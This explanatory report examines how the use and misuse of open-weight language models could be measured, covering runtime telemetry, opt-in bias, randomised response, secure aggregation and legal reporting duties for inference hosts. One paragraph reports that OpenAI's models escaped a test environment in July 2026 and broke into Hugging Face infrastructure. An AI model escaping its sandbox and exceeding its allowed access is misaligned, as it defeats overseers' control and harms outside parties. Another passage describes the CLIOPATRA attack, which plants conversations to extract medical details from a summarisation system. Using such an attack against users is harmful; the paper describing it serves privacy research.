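
The second rung, a hash of the model file, would fix the problem with architecture names. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash even if their names differ, and changing a single weight changes the hash. With a list of hashes for publicly available files, a collector could tell Meta's original Llama from a quantised copy or a public fine-tune. None of the programs above lists a model hash among the data it sends.

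The hash of a private fine-tune would not match any on the public list. If only one company has the file, the hash also works as a permanent ID for that company, even when the software uses a new random ID every day. The software could avoid this by sending only hashes that appear on the list and reporting everything else as "other", as TRL does with architectures. The collector then couldn't track individual private modifications, which may include the ones it most wants to know about.

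The fourth rung would take more work, because software would have to read each prompt to sort it. A small classifier on the user's machine could do this and send only totals, such as 40 programming requests and 3 translations. None of the runtimes described here reports such totals. Sorting would miss much of what matters for safety, because a request for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice looks the same whether it comes from an accountant or a fraudster.

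The makers of these tools chose which fields to collect for engineering reasons. vLLM's team wants to know which hardware and models to optimise for, and TRL's maintainers want to know which training methods they can drop. An engineer deciding whether to improve support for a graphics card doesn't need to know what the model writes. Detecting harm would require the higher rungs. Currently, a fraudster who runs a model on vLLM sends the same kind of report as a school, and can stop sending it by changing one setting.

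## How much could reports from volunteers prove?

Reports from a few thousand machines can describe how millions of people use a model, provided that chance decides which machines report. Suppose a share *p* of users does something, such as running a quantised model, and *n* randomly chosen users report whether they do. In 99 samples out of 100, the share in the sample will lie within a margin *e* of the true share if

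*n* = 2.576² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

The figure 2.576 comes from the bell curve that random errors follow, in which about 99% of results fall within 2.576 standard errors of the truth. A standard error is the typical size of a chance error. The product *p*(1 − *p*) has a maximum of 0.25, when half of all users do the thing. A margin of one percentage point therefore needs at most 2.576² × 0.25 / 0.01², or about 16,600 reports.

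The total number of users doesn't appear in the formula, so 16,600 reports are enough for a runtime with 100,000 users or with 100 million. A large user base also makes reporting less intrusive. *The Design of Transparent Telemetry* (2023), a proposal for the tools of the Go programming language, rounds the target to 16,000 reports a week. With a million participating machines, each has to report less than once a year, compared with about every six weeks if only 100,000 participate.

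### Who opts in

Volunteers select themselves, and there are usually few of them. According to *Opting In to Transparent Telemetry* (2023), a follow-up to the Go proposal, opt-in rates can be as low as a few percent, and nobody can measure them precisely because people who stay out send nothing. A low rate isn't a problem by itself. If 1% of three million installations opted in, 30,000 machines would be available, which is enough for the one-point margin. But that margin holds only if the decision to opt in is unrelated to what the reports measure.

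When the two are connected, the error is easy to calculate. Suppose the users who do something opt in at rate *r*₁ and everyone else opts in at rate *r*₀. The share among volunteers is then

*p* *r*₁ / (*p* *r*₁ + (1 − *p*) *r*₀)

Suppose, with rates invented for illustration, that 1% of users commit fraud with the model and 0.5% of those users opt in to sending reports, compared with 10% of everyone else. Among a million users, 10,000 commit fraud and 50 of them send reports, as do 99,000 of the other 990,000. The share of reporting users who commit fraud is then 50 out of 99,050, or about 0.05%, which is one-twentieth of the true rate. With 100 million users, the collector would receive 9.9 million reports, but the measured share would be the same.

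The result would also look misleadingly precise, because the usual formula for the margin of error allows only for chance and gives about 0.02 percentage points for the 99,050 reports. *Missing data as data* describes a better measure, the effective sample size, which is the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be as accurate as the self-selected data. It is roughly *f* / (1 − *f*) × 1/*ρ*², where *f* is the fraction of people who report and *ρ* is the correlation between reporting and the answer. In the fraud example, *f* is 9.9% and *ρ* is only about −0.03, but the 99,050 reports are still only about as accurate as 110 reports from randomly chosen people.

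Large surveys have gone wrong in this way. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India in 2021 with figures from the country's vaccination portal. Both overstated how many adults had received a first dose. The survey with a median sample of 25,000 was off by 37% on average, while the other, which was more carefully designed and had a median sample of 2,700, was off by 14%.

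### What could correct the bias

The standard remedy is weighting. Suppose Linux machines make up 60% of a runtime's installations but send only 30% of its reports. An analyst can count each Linux report twice and every other report 0.57 times, so that each group's share of the total matches its share of installations. *Opting In to Transparent Telemetry* predicts that people who read the project's blog or use a particular code editor would be more likely to see the invitation to opt in, and that people who install the software through a package manager would be less likely. The project could check such imbalances against its surveys of developers.

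Weighting by operating system, for example, works only if Linux users who volunteer resemble those who don't. The larger Indian survey's estimates were far off even after weighting. For a runtime, weighting by operating system or country would probably improve figures on hardware and model choice, since people rarely refuse telemetry because of which graphics card they have.

Weighting the reports would do little to improve estimates of misuse, because there is no outside figure for how many fraudsters use a model. When the behaviour is rare, the measured share is roughly the true share multiplied by *r*₁/*r*₀, where *r*₁ is the rate at which fraudsters opt in and *r*₀ is the rate for everyone else. A measured share of 0.05% could mean that 0.05% of users commit fraud, if fraudsters opt in as readily as everyone else, or that almost 5% do, if fraudsters are a hundred times less likely to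 opt in. An analyst cannot tell from the reports which is right.

Opt-out telemetry avoids part of the problem because it includes the many people who never open a settings menu. In 2017 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wanted to know which websites caused its users trouble. Fritzsche (2017), in *Usage of Differential Privacy & RAPPOR*, wrote that Mozilla had no way to get unbiased data of this kind through opt-in collection, and proposed an opt-out trial that would add random noise to each report. But someone using a model for fraud has a reason to turn reporting off. If 95% of ordinary users leave it on and only 5% of fraudsters do, the measured rate of fraud is again about twenty times too low. Removing the off switch wouldn't help much either, because anyone can delete the reporting code from an open-source runtime.

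### Hiding each answer with noise

Some people stay out because their answers are sensitive, though harmless to others. They might take part if a report revealed very little about its sender. The simplest way to achieve this is randomised response, which survey researchers developed in the 1960s and which Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014), in *RAPPOR*, explain with two coins. Suppose a runtime records whether its user asked for medical advice this week:

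1. The program flips a virtual coin. If it lands on tails, the program reports the truth.
2. If it lands on heads, the program flips again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

Users who asked for medical advice send "yes" 75% of the time, and other users send it 25% of the time, so a single "yes" proves little. Across many users, the coin flips average out. If *p* is the true share of users who asked for medical advice and *Y* is the share of "yes" reports, then *Y* = 0.25 + 0.5*p*, so an analyst can estimate *p* as 2(*Y* − 0.25). If 30% of reports are "yes", about 10% of users asked for medical advice.

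Randomised response is the simplest form of local differential privacy, a guarantee obtained by adding random noise to each report before it leaves the user's machine. The strength of the guarantee depends on a parameter, ε (epsilon). Changing a user's true answer can change the probability of any particular report by at most a factor of *e*^ε, where *e* is about 2.718. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. With two coins the factor is 75/25, or 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

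The protection weakens over time if the program flips new coins every week. Someone whose true answer never changes and who sends 75 "yes" reports out of 100 is almost certainly a "yes". RAPPOR, the Google system that Erlingsson and colleagues built, avoids this by permanently storing one noisy answer and adding fresh noise to it for each report. This works for a browser's home page, which seldom changes, but less well for what people ask a language model. Their questions change from week to week in related ways, and Erlingsson and colleagues warn that such patterns gradually weaken the privacy guarantee.

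Noise also greatly increases the number of reports needed. At ε = 1, a program using the standard form of randomised response sends the truth with probability *e*/(1 + *e*), or 73.1%, and the opposite answer otherwise. If the true share is 1%, the share of "yes" reports is 0.269 + 0.462 × 0.01, or about 27.4%. To recover the true share, the analyst subtracts 0.269 and divides by 0.462, which more than doubles any chance error. The standard error of the estimate is therefore

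√(0.274 × 0.726 / *n*) / 0.462

Reducing the standard error to 0.1 percentage points takes about 930,000 reports with noise. Without noise, the standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99 / *n*), so 9,900 reports are enough.

The rarer a behaviour is, the more reports it takes to detect. Erlingsson and colleagues calculate that, with ε at about 1.1, detecting something that 1% of users do takes a million reports. At 0.1% it takes 100 million, and at 0.01% it takes 10 billion, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

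Google tried RAPPOR in its Chrome browser on people who had agreed to send usage statistics, about 14 million of whom reported each day. Malicious software often changes a browser's home page without the user's consent, and Google wanted to know which pages such software was setting. The analysis could detect a page only if it appeared on at least roughly 14,000 machines. Fewer than 0.5% of the 8,616 candidate addresses passed the statistical test, but they accounted for about 85% of all home pages. The analysis found 31 unexpected home pages, not all of them necessarily malicious.

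This is the most encouraging precedent for finding abuse through volunteers, but the volunteers were the victims. They had no reason to hide a hijacked home page, and many probably didn't know they had one. With a language model, the reports would have to come from the people committing the fraud.

### Adding up reports that nobody can read

Local noise makes the total less accurate because every report adds its own. If somebody added up the true answers first, a little noise on the total would protect everyone. At ε = 1, that noise would typically change the total by about 1.4 people, which makes little difference when 99 of 9,900 users answer "yes". But users would have to trust whoever collected their true answers.

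Secure aggregation reduces the need for trust by letting a collector learn a total without seeing any individual report. In *Prio* (2017), an influential design, each user's program splits its number into random-looking pieces and sends them to separate servers. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023), which builds on Prio, describes the version with two servers. The first gets a random number *r*, and the second gets the true number minus *r*. The arithmetic wraps round at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock.

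For example, if the limit is 101 and Ana's true number is 3, her program might send 58 to the first server and 46 to the second, because 58 + 46 = 104, which wraps round to 3. If Ben's true number is 5, his program might send 90 and 16. The first server adds 58 and 90 and gets 47 after wrapping, while the second adds 46 and 16 and gets 62. When the servers combine their sums, 47 + 62 = 109, which wraps round to 8, the correct total. Neither server receives Ana's or Ben's true number. In the 2023 design, the servers share their sums only after a set number of people have contributed.

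Users still have to trust that the servers' operators won't pool their pieces. An open-source runtime would therefore need a second, independent organisation willing to run a server for years. *Opting In to Transparent Telemetry* gives this requirement, and the difficulty of explaining Prio to users, as reasons for not using Prio in Go. It argues that people may be more willing to join a simple system whose reports they can read, provided the reports contain nothing sensitive. That seems right for reports of software versions and model names, but less convincing for reports of conversation topics. The extra computation is a smaller obstacle, since Prio took 5.7 times as long as ordinary collection in a test with five servers.

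A total can also reveal one person's answer if an attacker controls every other report and subtracts the known answers. Designers therefore combine secure aggregation with noise. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes the newest system, which does this with a single message from each device. Google's earlier versions needed phones to stay online through several rounds of messages, which limited their use. The servers also run inside trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that hide data from the machine's operator and can prove which program is running. Researchers regularly find ways to leak information from such hardware, so the encryption provides a second layer of protection. Google plans to use the system to check how well Android's on-device safety features work.

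### Sorting prompts on the user's machine

These techniques add up numbers, so a program must first turn each conversation into a number. A runtime with a small classifier built in could do this in four steps:

1. When a conversation ends, the classifier assigns it to one category from a fixed public list.
2. The runtime adds one to that category's counter and stores no text.
3. At the end of the week it picks one of the user's conversations at random from the counts, so that heavy users don't dominate the results.
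4. It sends that conversation's category, protected by noise or split between servers.

As with the fixed lists in NVIDIA's telemetry, no private text can leave the machine by accident. A classifier error can only put a conversation in the wrong category.

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) gives two reasons for not sorting data on the user's device. Models small enough to run on a phone are less accurate at sorting, and running them slows the phone down. The system it describes, built at Google, instead encrypts the text and sends it to a trusted execution environment, where a larger model can sort it. The first reason is weaker for people who run open-weight models on their own computers, because the model Google used for sorting, Gemma 3 4B, is open-weight and small enough for many laptops. The second still applies, since someone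 short of memory may not want to run a second model alongside the first.

Google uses the system in Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on its Pixel phones. The system takes transcripts only from users who have turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone", according to Lagzdin and Ramage's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025). Gemma sorts the transcripts into topics, and Google's analysts receive only totals with noise added, at ε = 1 in the published example. The system can process up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch on ordinary processors, without graphics cards, according to Tandon's *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*. Recorder shows that a company can measure a mix of tasks without reading anyone's text. But the users who share transcripts are volunteers too, and neither the noise nor the hardware makes them typical of other users.

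### Fake reports

Anyone who controls a machine can make it send false reports. A company might do this to make its model look popular, or an opponent of telemetry might do it to ruin the data. When Go's developers discussed their plans in *telemetry in the Go toolchain*, one participant asked what would happen if somebody flooded the service with bogus data.

Cryptography offers only limited help. With Prio, each report comes with a proof that its form is valid, which the servers can check without seeing the contents. If the only valid answers are 0 and 1, the servers will reject a report of 5,000 but accept a false 1, because it looks the same as a true 1. Trusted hardware at the collector's end can prove what the server does with a report, but not that the report was honest.

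Local noise makes fake reports more damaging. If the true share is 1% and 1% of all reports are fakes that always answer "yes", the estimate rises to about 2% without noise and to about 2.6% with randomised response at ε = 1. The error is larger with noise because the fake answers aren't randomised, and the analyst's correction for randomisation magnifies them. Fakes that always answer "no" would lower the estimate to about 0.4% with the same noise, but would hardly change it without noise.

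A collector could limit the number of reports from each internet address, but someone who rents cloud machines can get many addresses. Requiring users to sign in would work better, but the collector would then know who they are. Many people who run models at home would probably refuse to sign in, which would bring back the selection bias.

### Rare categories and private summaries

A report can identify its sender without a name if it contains something unusual, such as the hash of a private fine-tune. Anyone who knows that only one company uses an obscure configuration could find it in published data and read the rest of that company's report. The usual defence is to drop any group of reports below a minimum size. This protects the company, but it also removes rare forms of abuse from the results. Cheu and colleagues point out that fake reports can defeat this defence by pushing a group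 over the threshold, so that the system publishes a group containing only one real person.

Recent work on summarising chatbot conversations shows that this danger is real. Anthropic's Clio uses language models to strip personal details from conversations with its chatbot, Claude, then groups similar conversations, drops small groups and summarises the rest. None of these steps mathematically guarantees privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) planted fake conversations in a local copy of Clio to make it reveal details from a target's chat. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the synthetic chats they targeted. The attack worked on fewer chats when Clio was processing more of them. An outside audit for Anthropic failed to re-identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues reply that it assumed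 a weaker attacker. A public scheme that collected text from volunteers would need to assume a strong attacker, because anyone could plant conversations in it.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google that does carry a privacy guarantee. The system adds noise both when it groups conversations and when it counts each group's size, then skips groups whose noisy size is too small. A language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes each summary from only the most frequent keywords, so it has no private text to repeat even if it ignores its instructions. The summaries are less specific as a result. *SHIP* (2026) continues this work, with tests on public and artificial data.

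In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini to make or edit images. They kept the total ε for all their statistics to 0.04 or less and dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations. The results still describe about 800 groups, from restaurant menus to chemistry diagrams, and show that nearly 80% of conversations about social and viral images involved people. The noise was too great for precise comparisons of how people worded their requests. The privacy guarantee applies to each conversation rather than each person, so it is weaker for someone who had many conversations in the sample.

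The study shows that researchers can get a detailed picture of ordinary tasks while maintaining strong privacy. However, Google could draw its sample at random because every Gemini conversation passes through its servers. A runtime's developers could use the same privacy methods, but their sample would be limited to volunteers.

### Which questions telemetry could answer

Telemetry would be most useful for comparing models' popularity. Suppose 30% of a runtime's users use a certain model, and they opt in at 12% while everyone else opts in at 8%. The model's share among volunteers would be 39%. That error is far larger than the one-point margin, but the reports would still show that the model is a major one, which download counts can't reliably do. Changes over time are more trustworthy than levels. The odds among volunteers (the number who use the model divided by the number who don't) equal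 the true odds multiplied by *r*₁/*r*₀. If that ratio stays the same, a doubling of the true odds also doubles the odds in the reports.

Software versions are another good subject for volunteer reports, because people have little reason to hide them and developers can act on rough figures. If a third of reporting machines run a release with a known security flaw, the developers should warn users even if the true share is 25% or 40%. Releases that predate the telemetry would send nothing, so the reports would miss the oldest copies, which are often the least secure.

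Volunteers' reports could also show the broad mix of tasks people use a model for, such as whether they use it mostly for programming or mostly for conversation, as long as the difference is large. The figures for health or companionship would probably be too low, since people are more likely to keep those uses private. Stronger privacy protection might reduce the undercount, and a developer could test this by offering different protections to randomly chosen users and comparing the results.

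Reports from volunteers can't show how common misuse is. Better privacy gives an embarrassed user a reason to join, but a fraudster gains nothing by reporting, however well the system hides the answer. If 50 volunteers reported fraud and all the reports were genuine, at least 50 people must have tried it, but the collector couldn't rule out fake reports. If no volunteer reported fraud, there might be no fraudsters, or they might all have left reporting off.

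## Could companies that host models be required to report on their use?

Every request to an inference host passes through the host's machines, so users can't change a setting to avoid being counted. A law requiring hosts to report use could therefore produce an accurate count of hosted use without relying on volunteers. Governments already make technology companies identify some customers and report some crimes and accidents. But none of the laws and proposals below requires a host to report how much people use each open-weight model, and the main laws on AI incidents apply to developers.

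### What hubs, hosts and compute providers can see

Legislators could place a reporting duty on model hubs, inference hosts or compute providers. These companies see very different things:

| | Model hub | Inference host | Compute provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model | the files someone downloads | the model that answers each request | usually unknown |
| How much use | nothing after the download | requests, tokens and times | hours of machine time |
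| What for | unknown | visible in the text during processing | unknown without looking inside the customer's machine |
| Who | an account or internet address | the paying customer | the paying customer |

Inference hosts are best placed to report on use. Most charge by the token, so they already count tokens for each customer and model. They know less about the people behind the requests, because the customer is often another company. A homework app with 50,000 pupils may be a single account. Some companies resell access to models run by other hosts, so the reseller and the host would both count the same request. A reporting rule would have to specify whose count goes into the total.

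One company can have several of these roles. Large cloud companies rent out machines with no model installed and also sell answers from models they have installed themselves. A law would therefore work better if it applied to a type of service instead of a type of company.

### Totals, incidents and identities

Hosts could be required to publish periodic totals showing how much people use each model. Each month, a host might report the number of requests, tokens and paying accounts for every model it offers, perhaps broken down by task. It could count customers' fine-tuned versions under the original model's name, which would also avoid listing a single company's private version separately.

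Usage figures would depend on the unit hosts report. An AI agent may send 200 requests to finish one job, while a person asking a question sends one. Tokens measure the work better than requests do, but models divide text differently, so the same page might be 500 tokens for one model and 650 for another. Hosts could also report characters of text, which would make models easier to compare.

If hosts had to report serious incidents or suspected misuse, an agency could investigate individual cases or warn other hosts. But it couldn't work out how common misuse is without also knowing how many requests the hosts handled and how thoroughly they checked for misuse.

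Under "know your customer" (KYC) rules, which come from banking, the host verifies who is paying and keeps a record in case an investigator needs it. These records can help police trace someone after a crime, but they don't show what most customers do with a model.

### The US proposal on cloud customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to check their customers' identities. According to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, the rule would cover American providers of "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), meaning computing resources on which customers can run software "that is not predefined".

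Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have to collect the customer's name, address, email address, phone number and payment details, and the places where the customer would use the service. It would also record the IP address and time of each access. If the customer were a company, the provider would need the names of the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it. The provider would keep all this for at least two years after the account closed or was last used. American customers would be exempt, but a provider would still have to ask everyone enough to find out who was American.

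Providers would keep these customer records in case law enforcement requested them, rather than routinely sending them to the government. Each provider would send the government an annual certificate describing how it checked identities, how many customers it had and how many foreign accounts remained unverified. Even full compliance would therefore not have shown how people use any particular model.

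Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that the proposal would also require a provider to tell the department when it knew that a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large AI model with abilities useful for malicious cyber activity. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider couldn't avoid the duty by choosing not to look. Providers would not have to report customers for running a finished model.

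On a plain reading, the proposal covers compute providers but not a host that only sells answers from a fixed list of models, because that host's customers send text and can't install software. A host that rents customers a dedicated machine to run their own code might be covered. The trade group i2Coalition (2024) objected that the definition of an IaaS product lacked "a coherent and rational scope" and that the rule did not reflect which companies actually have access to customer information. The second objection would apply equally to inference hosts that sell through resellers.

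The proposal has made little visible progress since the consultation closed on 29 April 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* (2024) still lists the responses as being processed. Of the two executive orders behind the proposal, Order 14110 is no longer in force, and Order 13984 dates from the end of President Trump's first term.

A company that runs a model may not know who its users are. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time. The same order to a host of an open-weight model would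 have less effect, since customers could move to another host or run the weights themselves.

### The 2026 rule on remote access to chips

A newer US rule affects some companies that run models for others. For years, American export controls restricted shipping advanced chips to China but not renting the same chips over the internet. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein traces this position to a 2009 Commerce Department opinion. On 19 November 2026, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed the exception with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

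The rule requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The restriction covers running models as well as training them. Data centres must check who their customers are and who owns those customers.

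Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. NVIDIA's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. If eight H100s can run one copy of Llama 3.1 405B, a data centre could supply enough computing power for 94 copies before it needed a licence.

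The rule could apply to an inference host that runs models for Chinese companies on a large scale, or to a Chinese host that rents chips abroad. The licence requirement depends on who receives the computing power and how much they receive, whether or not the chips run an open-weight model. Data centres already supplying more than the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

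An earlier rule, from January 2026, sets conditions on chips that the United States allows into China. The receiving company must have "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). If that company rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that nobody will transfer model weights trained on the chips to users not named in the licence, unless the department agrees, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. This seems to prevent the company's customers from publishing those weights without permission.

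The government could use these licences to get figures from hosts outside the United States, by making them report usage totals as a condition of receiving the chips, as it already does with customer checks. It would have less power over hosts that use Chinese chips, and those hosts might attract the customers who most want to avoid attention.

### Duties to report crimes

The closest precedent is the US law on child sexual abuse material. Section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires an online service that learns of apparent material of this kind to report it to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit clearing house. The duty covers "remote computing services", which federal law defines as storage or processing offered to the public over a communications network. An inference host fits that definition fairly well, even if it trained none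 of its models.

The law does not require services to search for the material. This limits the value of the reports as a measure of abuse, since a company that searches more will file more of them. But if the government ordered a company to search private messages, courts might treat the company as the government's agent and apply the constitutional limits on searches without a warrant.

Some members of Congress want similar reporting for other crimes. The *Cooper Davis and Devin Norring Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in July 2025, would require remote computing services to report certain drug offences to the Attorney General. It would probably apply to an inference host that learned a customer was using a model to sell illegal drugs, but it would not produce figures about the host's other customers.

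The Cloud Security Act, a June 2026 bill, would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*. The bill's other sponsor, John Moolenaar, said in the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation to Close Loophole* (2026) that it would require cloud platforms to verify their users' identities. The difference matters to hosts because compulsory checks would affect every customer, while permission to report would help a company that already has suspicions.

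### Duties to report AI incidents

Incident laws written specifically for AI mostly leave hosts out. The EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to health and disruption of critical infrastructure, to the AI Office. A company that only serves somebody else's model is not its developer, so this requirement does not cover it. According to Tse and colleagues, a company that modifies the model may take on the developer's duties, but only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Ordinary quantisation would probably not qualify.

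The Act has separate incident rules for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring or medical devices. These could apply to a host that sold a finished hiring tool under its own name, but probably not to a host whose customer built the tool, because the customer would be the seller.

The victim in the first prominent case under the Act was a hub, Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal security evaluation and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI told the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones. OpenAI knew what had happened because the models were running on its own systems. If a customer of an independent host had caused similar damage with an open-weight model, the developer would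 have had a duty to report it but might never have heard about it.

State laws in California and New York also don't require a company to report safety incidents merely because it hosts a model. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers, meaning companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power, to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours. California also has a channel for the public to report incidents, which a host there could use voluntarily.

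A simple amendment would narrow the gap by requiring hosts to notify the developer and the relevant agency when they learn that a model they serve has contributed to serious harm. Hosts would not have to read customers' requests, and developers of open-weight models would get information they are assumed to have under their own duties. Hosts would still depend on a victim, customer or police officer to tell them what had happened.

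### Why most alarms would be false

A law could go further and require hosts to look for misuse. But harmful requests are rare, so even a very accurate detector will flag mostly harmless ones.

Suppose a host handles 100 million requests in a month and one in 100,000, or 1,000 in total, is harmful. A detector that catches 99% of the harmful requests finds 990. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 99,999,000 harmless ones, it adds 99,999 false alarms. Only about 1% of the 100,989 flags are correct.

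If the host had to report every flag, the agency would receive about 100 reports on innocent customers for each useful one. The innocent customers would include novelists, nurses and security researchers, whose ordinary questions can resemble dangerous ones. Checking each flag for one minute would take one person about 1,680 hours, or 42 working weeks. And if the law punished hosts for missing a case but not for reporting an innocent customer, they would have good reason to forward every flag unchecked.

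A second detector would help a lot if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. With the same error rates, it would keep 980 of the 990 correct flags and only about 100 of the false ones, so roughly 91% of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice, the detectors would tend to make the same mistakes, and both are likely to wrongly flag a thriller writer's question about poison.

Services that look for known child abuse images have an easier task. They commonly compare a file's hash, or a similar code that changes little when the image is slightly edited, with codes for images that people have already reviewed, so a match is strong evidence. There is no equivalent list of harmful requests to a language model, and the same words can be innocent from one person and criminal from another.

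Totals are more forgiving because nobody has to decide whether a particular customer is guilty. If a host handles *N* requests and its detector raises *F* flags, catches a share *s* of harmful requests and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, the estimated number of harmful requests is

(*F* − *fN*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, this gives (100,989 − 100,000) / 0.989, or 1,000, which is correct. But the estimate is very sensitive to *f*. If the true rate of false alarms were 0.11% and the host still assumed 0.1%, the formula would give about 11,100 harmful requests, eleven times the true number. Hosts' figures could easily differ more because of their detectors than because of how their customers use the models.

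Checking a random sample of flags works better. If reviewers read 2,000 of the 100,989 flags, they should find about 20 that are correct, with a typical chance error of four or five, or about a fifth. That error doesn't account for harmful requests that the detector missed or mistakes by the reviewers. The reviewers would also read about 1,980 private requests from customers who did nothing wrong.

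These errors matter little for common uses. If 30 million of the requests were about programming, a detector with the same error rates would raise about 29.8 million flags, and 99.8% of them would be correct. Hosts could therefore publish reliable totals by task long before they could do so for rare crimes. For suspected misuse, a duty to report cases that a person has confirmed seems much more workable than a duty to report whatever a detector flags.

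### What hosts might object to

Some hosts promise not to log their customers' requests. They could still report totals, because a program can count each request and then discard the text. It could sort requests by task in the same way. Incident reports are harder, because if police ask in June about a request from March, a host without logs can't check it. A law could require hosts to keep the text, but every host would then hold private conversations that thieves or investigators might want. That risk seems unjustified for measuring use, since counters would be enough.

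In confidential computing, the host runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, which keeps even the host's own staff from reading requests. The program inside could still count tokens and release a monthly total, and customers could verify that it released nothing else. It could also include a detector that reported suspicious customers by name, but few people would choose a confidential service that did this.

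Cost is a more serious objection to some duties than to others. A host that bills by the token could report total usage with little extra work, but identity checks cost money for every new customer, and human review costs money for every flag. In its 2024 proposal, the Commerce Department said each provider's programme should suit its size and offered exemptions to providers with approved schemes for deterring abuse. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, accepted the security aim in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but warned against undermining the cloud's role in commerce.

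Exempting small hosts would have little effect on usage totals. If the exempt hosts handled 5% of hosted requests, the published figure would be 5% too low, and an occasional survey of those hosts could correct it. The same exemption would badly weaken identity checks, because people with something to hide could use a list of exempt hosts to choose one.

Customers can also move to a foreign host or a private machine. How many would do so depends on what the rule requires. A business has little reason to leave a host for publishing the total number of tokens its customers sent to Llama. A passport check, however, would drive away some people who value privacy or lack documents. It would also drive away some criminals, while others would stay and use stolen identities, so a fall in reported abuse after the checks began would be hard to interpret.

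Moving also costs less than the price of the hardware, because users can rent processors. The $200,000 estimate for running Llama 3.1 405B is the cost of buying them. Renting eight processors at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost $24 an hour. Extending identity checks to compute providers would make renting less anonymous, but it would not show how renters use the model.

The law on disclosing communications is another obstacle for American hosts. According to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, companies generally may not give customers' content or records to the government. Exceptions include emergencies that threaten someone's life and reports of child abuse material. Congress could add another exception, but it would need to decide which suspicions justify disclosure. A total covering thousands of customers is much less likely to count as a customer's record. Europe's data-protection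 law raises separate questions, though these too are mostly about information on individuals.

### How much use passes through hosts?

The best argument for a reporting duty is that hosts may handle much of the use of the largest models. Running one can take eight high-end processors, which few people own, but a host can share the cost among thousands of customers. The most capable models also tend to be large, so hosts may see a lot of the use that worries governments most. Usage totals from a few companies could therefore show far more than reports from volunteers do.

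There is little direct evidence of how much open-weight model use goes through hosts. Tse and colleagues write that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to serve and fine-tune, but they don't estimate the share of use that is hosted. Download counts can't establish it either.

Hardware limits also don't prevent people from running large models themselves. At two bytes per weight, a model with 405 billion weights takes up 810 gigabytes. Quantised to four bits per weight, it takes up about 203 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of an expensive workstation. It would run slowly and lose some accuracy, but a patient user might accept that. Large companies can also buy hardware that runs the model at full speed to keep their data private, and they could account for a substantial part of total use.

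Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest models is concentrated among well-resourced actors because these models need so much computing power. This weakens the case for using hosts to find serious misuse, since those actors can most easily buy or rent their own machines. ITIF describes one such group, the hackers known as Volt Typhoon, who kept access to some victims' systems for at least five years and adapted their methods to each target. A group that patient would probably not use a host that reports on its customers, so hosts are more likely to see careless or less skilled offenders.

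Even if no one knew what share of a model's use went through hosts, the hosts' totals would still be useful as a minimum. If hosts reported a billion requests to a model in one month, the model would have received at least that many. A developer could use that figure in a risk report in place of an assumption, and a regulator could use a sudden rise to decide which model to examine first.

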